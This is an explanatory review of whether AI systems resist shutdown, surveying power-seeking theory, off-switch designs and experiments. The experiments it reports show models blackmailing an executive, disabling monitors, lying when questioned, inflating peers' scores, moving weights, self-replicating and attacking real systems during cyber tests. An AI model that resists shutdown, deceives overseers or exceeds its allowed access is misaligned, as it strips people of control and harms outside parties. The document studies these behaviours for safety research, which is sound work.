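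These theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems rarely behave optimally, and designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues concede both points, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise and suspect that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work by Krakovna and Kramar, who in 2023 considered all the goals that would have produced the same good behaviour in training. They argued that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not generally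 aim at reward. If he is right, a proof about reward-maximising policies may not apply to them.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed an off-switch game in which a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act without consulting its owner, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the owner, but it isn't sure what that is.

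Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It believes there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner would be glad (+10) and a 40 per cent chance that she would be horrified (−10). Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the owner will let it go ahead if the action is good and switch it off if the action is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by waiting, and disabling the switch would leave it worse off by its own standards.

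Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the owner always chooses what is best for her. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A press of the switch is useful evidence that the robot's plan was a mistake or, in terms of the inequality, that V_off is higher than V_on.

Real owners make mistakes. Suppose this one makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the robot's action would be good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 40 per cent. The robot also puts its own chance of being wrong at 40 per cent. The two figures match because the possible gain and loss are the same size. In that case, the robot should wait if its owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

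A robot that is 95 per cent sure it is right will therefore overrule an owner who is wrong one time in ten. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confidently wrong would ignore its owner for the same reason.

Making the robot very unsure of everything wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would then be of little use. The game also leaves out the possibility that the robot could learn what its owner wants from another source. In that case, it might disable the switch, look for the answer, and decide for itself. The result also depends on the robot's goal being the owner's good. The translator, whose goal is finished pages, would learn nothing relevant to that goal from being switched off.

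### Is what is useful also worth doing?

Philosophers have attacked several steps of the argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow mainly attacks the premise about costs. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time that he values more and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence would face much lower costs in acquiring money or technology. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so saying that a superintelligence's costs will be low makes a claim about its desires, which Bostrom's argument treats as unknown.

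Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for better technology or a stock of resources, since acquiring them would delay the milk. This is a good objection to some entries on Bostrom's list but not to self-preservation, because the agent can't deliver the milk if someone switches it off first.

In a more general argument, Gallow imagines that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep its present desires, and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

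Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes random goals but is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He describes each situation by the lotteries it offers the agent, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which covers what might happen without it. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and can also choose others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of lotteries. If that set lets the agent improve its chances of any outcome it might prefer, it will almost certainly choose it and will accept some small risk to get it.

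Much of the disagreement about survival seems to depend on whether doing nothing is equivalent to being dead. Gallow points out that an agent could have the sole goal of ending its own existence, which being idle would not achieve. If agents were as likely to care about their own death as about anything else, survival would have no special advantage. For ordinary tasks, Tarsney's assumption that being idle and being dead are equivalent seems closer to the truth. Someone who wants an archive translated, for example, cares about the pages, not about whether the translator is idle or switched off.

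Tarsney cautions that this prediction has limits, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power lets us predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can veto an outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome succeeds with probability 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. We can't say which situation gives the agent more power without knowing how many of the outcomes it would accept.

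The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It is weaker in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky. Tarsney does not defend the further claims that AI systems will have goals that resemble randomly chosen ones, or that training is unlikely to remove the tendency.

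In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the argument depends mostly on these further claims. Like Gallow, he disputes the premise about downsides, but he emphasises that agents have more than one goal. He would find the money from a bank robbery useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might likewise find it useful to stay on but decide against sabotage because of its other goals. Even an agent that did resist shutdown need not go nearly as far as disempowering humanity.

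He also has two objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. In one, he replaces the Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten places to stay and the room has two, the highest reward lies in Dreamland in ten out of twelve cases. The reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance now predicts that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay there. If that is correct, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If a sensible agent would treat all these dreams as much the same as being off, the number of states does not reliably predict its behaviour.

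This is a serious problem for arguments that count states. It is less of a problem for Tarsney's comparison of lotteries, because an agent that stays out of Dreamland can presumably count sheep too, and can also do other things.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one, because his upbringing made it unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Similarly, training might reliably produce AI systems that accept shutdown, even if most shuffled versions of their goals would lead them to resist it.

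Tarsney replies, in effect, that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. But developers do know something about the goals, because they chose the training. As evidence that training leads to good values, Thorstad cites a conversation in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This is rather weak evidence, since a model's answer about an imaginary case may differ from what an agent does when a real instruction interrupts its work. The dispute is about how well developers can shape an agent's goals, and the theorems can't settle that either, because they describe what to expect from goals that nobody has shaped.

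In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin disputes the premise that certain actions make success more likely. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not one full of holes. Bostrom's argument therefore needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports the conclusion that nearly every superintelligence would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

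Sharadin's objection may not affect the narrower case of shutdown. The inequality doesn't depend on a general theory of promotion, because it compares two specific actions, complying and resisting, by how well each is likely to turn out. In the translator's case, the difference is 600 pages. The objection is stronger against claims about almost any goal in almost any situation, where nobody has specified the alternative to acquiring resources.

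### Designs that escape the argument

If any of the four premises is false of a system, it has no instrumental reason to resist shutdown, so designers can choose which one to make false. One option is to give the system a short horizon. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the reward in the next state. It would compare only Off and the entrance to the room, so with random rewards it would be equally likely to choose either.

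A less extreme version would give the translator credit only for pages finished by five o'clock. It would then have no reason to resist a shutdown at six, though it would still have one at four. The disadvantage is that many useful jobs take months. A small goal with no deadline can still give a system a reason to keep running. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them and keep recounting as long as each check slightly increased its confidence that there were 32 and it had nothing better to do.

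Another option is to give the system goals about its conduct, such as following instructions or never tampering with a shutdown script. Resisting would then violate one of its own goals, which adds to C in the inequality. If the translator valued not tampering as much as translating 500 pages, it would leave the script alone in the original example, where resisting gained 300. But a large enough gain can outweigh any finite value, so with 10,000 pages left to translate, it would tamper unless the rule against tampering were absolute.

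The wording of such a rule also matters. An agent that must not tamper with scripts has a goal about what it does now. But if its goal is to minimize all tampering, now and later, that goal is about the future again, and the agent might resist shutdown to keep guarding the scripts. Tarsney accepts that if agents can have goals about their own conduct, no claim that all agents seek power can hold, because an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking it.

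Developers could also make the agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its goal so that V_on equals V_off. The translator, for example, could receive credit for the 600 missing pages whenever someone shuts it down. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so even a slight drawback makes resisting a bad idea. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this approach in 2015. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe its main weakness, which is that the robot is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. The credit also has to be exact. With 700 pages of credit instead of 600, the translator would do better by getting itself shut down, and might misbehave to make that happen.

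Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong applied a related idea to training. They treated each interruption as an outside force that temporarily changes the agent's behaviour, and showed that certain learning methods then arrive at the same policy as they would without interruptions. An agent trained this way does not learn to avoid interruptions.

Finally, an agent could settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best one, as the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. A translator that only has to translate 400 pages can stop there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because one easy way to get a good enough result is to build a powerful second agent that does look for the best one.

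Chin identifies a problem that any of these designs will face in practice. People want agents for long projects because the agents don't give up when something goes wrong, but an agent that has learned to work around a missing file or a crashed server can treat a shutdown order as another obstacle.

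## Do today's AI systems resist shutdown?

Some AI systems resist shutdown in tests, but adding one sentence to the instructions can reduce a model's resistance from most runs to almost none. Researchers began running such tests in earnest around the end of 2024, when language models could use software tools well enough to act to prevent their own shutdown. Most of these tests deliberately pressure the model, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it tends to do in ordinary use.

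### The main experiments

In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published one of the earliest sets of results. It gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it find internal messages suggesting that its developers would soon replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of tests, and tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 per cent. In another test, where its goal conflicted with what the user wanted, o1 secretly changed the results to suit the goal 19 per cent of the time. When asked what it had done, it denied the action or gave a different explanation in 99 per cent of cases.

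Without the strong wording, the rate of attempts to disable the monitoring fell below 1 per cent. Apollo tested whether o1 could recognise scheming as a way to reach its goal, not how often it would scheme in normal work.

Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, ran a simpler test in 2025. A model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model prevented the shutdown and answered further problems. In the first trials, according to Chin, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models nearly always complied.

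Palisade later tested 13 models. ScienceAlert reports that eight of them interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials, and that six still did so after an instruction to allow it. These counts don't distinguish a model that resisted once from one that resisted 900 times, so the rates are more informative. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives them for the three most capable models. With no instruction about how to respond, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A line in the user's message telling them to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the message added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

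Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under the stricter wording. The difference is probably due to where the instruction appeared. Palisade put it in the user's message in some versions and in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, in others. If so, Grok 4 followed the instruction in the user's message but ignored it in the system prompt, even though developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more weight.

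Palisade also varied what shutdown would mean. Models resisted more often, Chin reports, when a message told them that they would never run again.

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a version with a robot dog. A language model controlled the dog, saw through its camera and had to patrol a room with a big red shutdown button. When the model saw a human press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent, but the ten trials show that the behaviour can occur outside a purely virtual setting. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation.

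The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models from several companies. As a commentary from LawAI explains, researchers told each model that a company had bought it to work as an email agent. They gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, along with the company's email archive and the tools to send messages. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal.

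Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. According to Chin, telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it. Anthropic said it had seen nothing similar in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. A scenario built for that purpose can show that a behaviour is possible, but the rate at which it occurs there shouldn't be used as an estimate for ordinary offices.

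### Why do models resist?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each predicts that a different change would affect the behaviour.

| Explanation | What should make a difference |
|---|---|
| A wish to survive | How final the shutdown is, even with no task left to do |
| Pursuit of the task | Whether the shutdown comes before or after the task is complete |
| Ambiguous instructions | A clear statement of which instruction comes first |
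| Imitation of stories | The stories about AI in the training data |
| Recognition of a test | Signs that the situation is real or staged |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, tested several of these changes on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, using a close copy of Palisade's set-up. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown clear priority and told the models to comply by continuing to request the next task. The team ran this version 1,000 times with Gemini and 500 times with each OpenAI model. Finding no cases in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out a true rate of about 0.3 per cent, but that is far below 79 in 100.

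The team then gave the models more reason to resist by telling them that the shutdown would wipe them so a newer model could replace them. They still complied every time. In a separate control, the team returned to the original, less explicit instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models again complied every time.

That control is the best evidence against a strong wish to survive, because a system with such a wish would have as much reason to resist after the last maths problem as before it. It fits the view that the models were trying to finish a task. The effect of the wording suggests that they were also unsure whether the task or the shutdown order took priority. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. In two runs out of three, Grok 4, which the DeepMind team did not test, disobeyed a fairly clear instruction to allow a shutdown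 even if that left the task unfinished.

Palisade's finding about models that would "never run again" suggests the opposite. The two results are compatible if the models weakly prefer to stay in operation but a clear order overrides that preference. DeepMind's team tested the threat of deletion only together with such an order, so its experiment could not have detected a weak preference.

Palisade's researchers suspect that the push to finish tasks comes partly from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. According to Chin, they point to training on maths and coding problems, where the reward depends mainly on a correct final answer. A model trained this way may learn to get around obstacles to the answer, including some of its instructions.

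Resistance to shutdown can still be harmful when it comes from the task a user set. A model that blocks its shutdown to finish a list of problems is preserving itself as a means to an end, as in the instrumental argument, whether or not it values its own existence. If the goal comes from the user's message, the user can limit it by adding another sentence, but a goal that the model acquired in training and carried from one job to the next would be much harder to restrain.

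The blackmail in Anthropic's scenario is harder to explain by the task alone. In one variation, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would share their priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that because they had served the company well, removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement would share their priorities. A few reasoned directly that self-preservation was important. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

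Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from Anthropic in research from March 2026. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that DeepMind traced most of the earlier blackmail and sabotage to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and the companies that use these models hardly ever write such prompts. The results may differ because of the models or the details of the scenarios. Either way, the rate of blackmail or sabotage in one scenario is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

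Thorstad argues that Palisade's experiments give little reason to expect a system to resist shutdown when its actions are about to cause a catastrophe, because they involved a single task with no significant harm at stake. He also notes that when models were instructed to comply with shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models. This is a fair reading of Palisade's experiments, which used maths problems. Anthropic's scenario, however, did involve harm to a fictional person, and several models went ahead with the harmful action after describing the harm in their reasoning.

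### Stories, tests and training

Anthropic changed the stories that models are trained on to test whether models imitate them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible origins of the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, the training that builds skills might have done so, or safety training might have left a gap. Before a model learns to be an assistant, it learns to predict a huge amount of text, including a good deal of science fiction about dangerous AI. In a situation that safety training hadn't covered, it might fall back on what a fictional AI would do.

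Kutasov and colleagues favour this last explanation. Safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included no examples of tool use, whereas the blackmail scenario casts the model as an agent with an email account. The researchers also found that, in a test where Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often if the scenario called it something other than Claude. The training had apparently tied good behaviour to the character named Claude, and some of that behaviour was lost when the model played a different character.

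The researchers then had a model write new stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. They trained models on these stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act. The largest version cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

This supports the imitation explanation, but not conclusively. The stories describe a character's reasons for acting well, so they may have taught the model better values as well as a new stereotype of AI. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. They also reject the idea that rewards for skills caused the problem, partly because further reinforcement learning made their experimental models better behaved. But that training used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it did little to test Palisade's suspicion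 about maths and coding.

In the same work, the team tried to remove the behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

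The team got the same improvement from a set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a careful answer. The model itself is not in danger in these conversations. This suggests that the resistance did not come from a deep attachment to staying in operation, since training on other people's problems was enough to weaken it.

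The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic-misalignment test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The zero for Opus 4.5 is therefore more informative, although Anthropic acknowledges that its tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

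Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the famous blackmail scenario, which complicates the results. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose original training on text ended before Anthropic published the scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran into it when testing a way of prompting models to reason about ethical conflicts. The paper replicated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage. Every model clearly refused to commit espionage, and in the blackmail scenario the models mostly refused or ran out of space while still working towards a refusal. With so little misbehaviour to reduce, the experiment couldn't show whether the new prompts helped. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

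Models can also recognise a test they have never seen, which can lower the measured rate of resistance in some experiments and raise it in others. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Chin reports, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test. The published rate for that scenario may therefore be too low. In DeepMind's version of the maths test, Gemini often took the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle. This possibility came up in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply. When Gemini was told in advance to accept shutdown, there were fewer failures, but the possibility came up in 89 per cent of them. The suspicion probably raised the failure rate, since getting past an obstacle is the right thing to do in a puzzle.

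### Models that protect other models

In 2026 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses found that models also act to keep other models running. Kahn reports that they tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each model worked for a fictional AI company, either grading a second model or managing the server files that held that model's weights. If it did the job honestly, the company would shut the second model down. Nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown, and according to Dawn Song, who led the work, the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

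All seven models protected their peers at significant rates. They inflated scores, interfered with shutdown settings or moved the other model's weights to safety. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to carry out the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The models protected even peers that had been uncooperative, though less strongly.

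A wish to survive doesn't explain this very well, since the model under threat was a different one. Pursuit of the task explains it even less, because the models did their assigned work badly to protect the peer. Song and her colleagues list four possible causes: role-play, patterns in the training data, an overextended idea of harm from safety training, and a real motive to preserve models. Fortune (2026) quotes their suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Claude's demand for an appeal fits that suggestion, because people raise the same objection when an employer dismisses someone unfairly. The researchers had not yet tested whether models would do as much to protect a human employee's job, which would help to show whether they protect only other AIs.

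Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a peer present and 1 per cent without one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports similar results from a separate experiment. When GPT-4o faced a decision about its own shutdown, it preserved itself in 1 per cent of trials if the scenario mentioned no other model and 43 per cent if it did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent. A general drive to survive should not depend on a peer being present, so these increases suggest that the models respond largely to the kind of situation the text describes. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, its peer would "lose its partner".

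*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would resist changes to another model. In the scenario, an agent on a fictional research project has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, but the project leader has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done and let the experiment appear successful. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, though many stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

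Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They had searched for scenarios that produce bad behaviour and adapted this one to a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that secretly interferes one time in ten would show no cases in 20 runs about 12 per cent of the time. Gemini interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. Those proportions are too close, and the numbers too small, to show that suspicion of a test caused the behaviour.

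A longer-running experiment makes a general survival drive look even less likely. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, from September 2026, describes Emergence World, a simulation in which groups of agents interact for weeks or months and receive live news and weather. The agents turned to crime, and some destroyed themselves. Emergence, the company behind the simulation, says the agents had time to develop distinct personalities. An agent that destroys itself isn't maximising its chance of survival. But it may have been playing a character, so the result is weak evidence about what an agent would do if a real operator tried to switch it off.

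### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and systems during tests of their hacking skills. These cases avoid one weakness of the staged scenarios, whose targets were fictional. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported incidents. In both sets of tests, agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding secret data on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic's models had been told they had no access but had it because of a configuration error.

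Anthropic first described the incidents in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It thought the models had attacked real organisations because they believed everything was part of the simulation. In September, after finding a fourth case, Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment. It instead attributed the attacks to the models' biased reasoning about whether the targets were real and their reckless determination to finish the task.

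The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, piece by piece. They judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps.

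Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was a live system on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 per cent of replays.

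None of this amounts to self-preservation. Nobody was threatening to shut the models down, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to escape oversight. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't, which is some evidence against a wish to keep running.

The behaviour in AISI's *Incident Report* looks more like self-protection at first. The report covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned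 the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered taking on a new identity. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent covered its tracks to protect its plan for solving the challenge. AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed them towards forbidden ones. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were affecting the real world. In October 2026 AISI published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's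 incident*, of why Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project.

The incidents still matter for shutdown, because an agent that ignores the limits of its task may also ignore an order to stop. Anthropic came close to testing this in replays where researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were within bounds. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before its next step, in 55 per cent when there was one step in between, and in 40 per cent when there were three. If orders to accept shutdown lose their effect in the same way, an instruction that works in a short maths test could fail many hours into a long job. Newer models may be less prone to carrying on past their limits. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs,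 compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But they did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the lower rate may not carry over to real systems.

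## Why would an AI copy itself, and can it?

An AI system with a goal has a reason to copy itself if copying would help the goal more than hinder it. Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly seen AI agents set up working copies of themselves when told to. They have seen much less unrequested copying, and most of it happened where extra copies were a reasonable way to do the job.

### What copies are worth

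If someone deleted the agent with 600 pages left to translate, a copy could carry on. Ten copies could divide the pages and finish in a little over half a day, instead of the six days one program would need. A copy could also work where the original can't, such as inside an archive that doesn't let documents leave the building. But copies won't speed up a job that can't be divided, such as a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

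How well copies insure an AI against deletion depends on how people would remove them. Suppose the operators delete each copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A single copy then has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. With ten copies, the chance that all are deleted is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 65 per cent. With 44 copies, the chance that at least one survives rises to 99 per cent.

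This calculation no longer holds if a single event can remove every copy. Suppose the agent rents all its servers through one account, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the hosting company closes it, which would remove every copy. If the account stays open, the operators still delete each copy with probability 0.5. Each copy's chance of being removed is the same as before, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the chance that at least one of ten copies survives is now only about 20 per cent. Having ten thousand copies would barely raise it.

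Whatever removes one exact copy is especially likely to remove the others. They have the same bugs, and anyone who has found one copy knows which files to look for elsewhere.

Copies also use resources. The weights of a model with 72 billion parameters take up about 144 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and every running copy needs that much memory, normally on expensive chips. Each copy makes detection more likely too. If each copy independently has a 5 per cent chance of attracting attention, and investigators who find one can trace the rest, running ten copies instead of one raises the chance of losing everything from 5 to 40 per cent.

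Finally, copies may come to disagree, because they start out alike but then receive different documents and instructions. One translator might choose a different English name for a village and start "correcting" the pages that the others have finished. The agent therefore has to consider how far it can trust a copy to keep working towards the goal, just as it would with a newer program due to replace it.

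If an agent has a reliable copy elsewhere, it has less reason to resist its own shutdown. The copy raises V_off in the inequality for resisting, because the work continues after the original stops. So an instance may accept shutdown only because another is still running.

### What counts as a copy of oneself?

Companies already use the same model weights to run thousands of conversations at once. The instance in each conversation has the same abilities and trained habits, but one may be writing a poem while another fixes a bug. This isn't self-replication, because the company, not the model, starts and stops the instances.

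Whether a copy would be useful to an agent depends on where the agent's goal is stored. The translator's goal comes from its instructions. If it copied only its weights, the new instance would wait for a task and might get a different one. If it also copied the instructions but not its record of finished pages, the new instance would start again from page one. A goal learned in training would be stored in the weights, so copying the weights would also copy the goal.

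An agent can also copy its instructions and memory without its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how agents like OpenClaw could do this. A small set of text files defines such an agent, and an open-source program connects it to a language model. The agent only has to copy the text files to another machine, which is far easier than moving the model's weights. But the copy relies more on outside services, and if it runs on a different model, it may lose any goals that came from the first model's training.

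In an experiment reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), open-weight models copied their own weights to a second computer. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This required many of the same skills as self-replication, but when Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, the second computer was running Qwen rather than another copy of Claude.

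Whether an AI copies itself or installs a different model may not matter much for the instrumental argument. An AI translator whose only goal is to finish translating pages could do as well by installing Qwen as by copying itself, or better if Qwen were cheaper to run.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to reproduce. His scheme has four parts:

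- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller

The controller first has the constructor follow the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The new machine has everything it needs to repeat the process.

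Von Neumann's scheme avoids an apparent regress, in which a machine containing a complete plan of itself would also need a plan of the plan, and so on forever. His description covers only the machine's other three parts. The constructor follows the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Living cells similarly use their DNA as instructions for making proteins and copy it for their daughter cells.

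An AI agent has a rough equivalent of each part. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists the files that made up the agents tested at Fudan University in Shanghai. One folder held the model's weights, the code that let it use tools, the scripts for starting it and a list of other software it needed.

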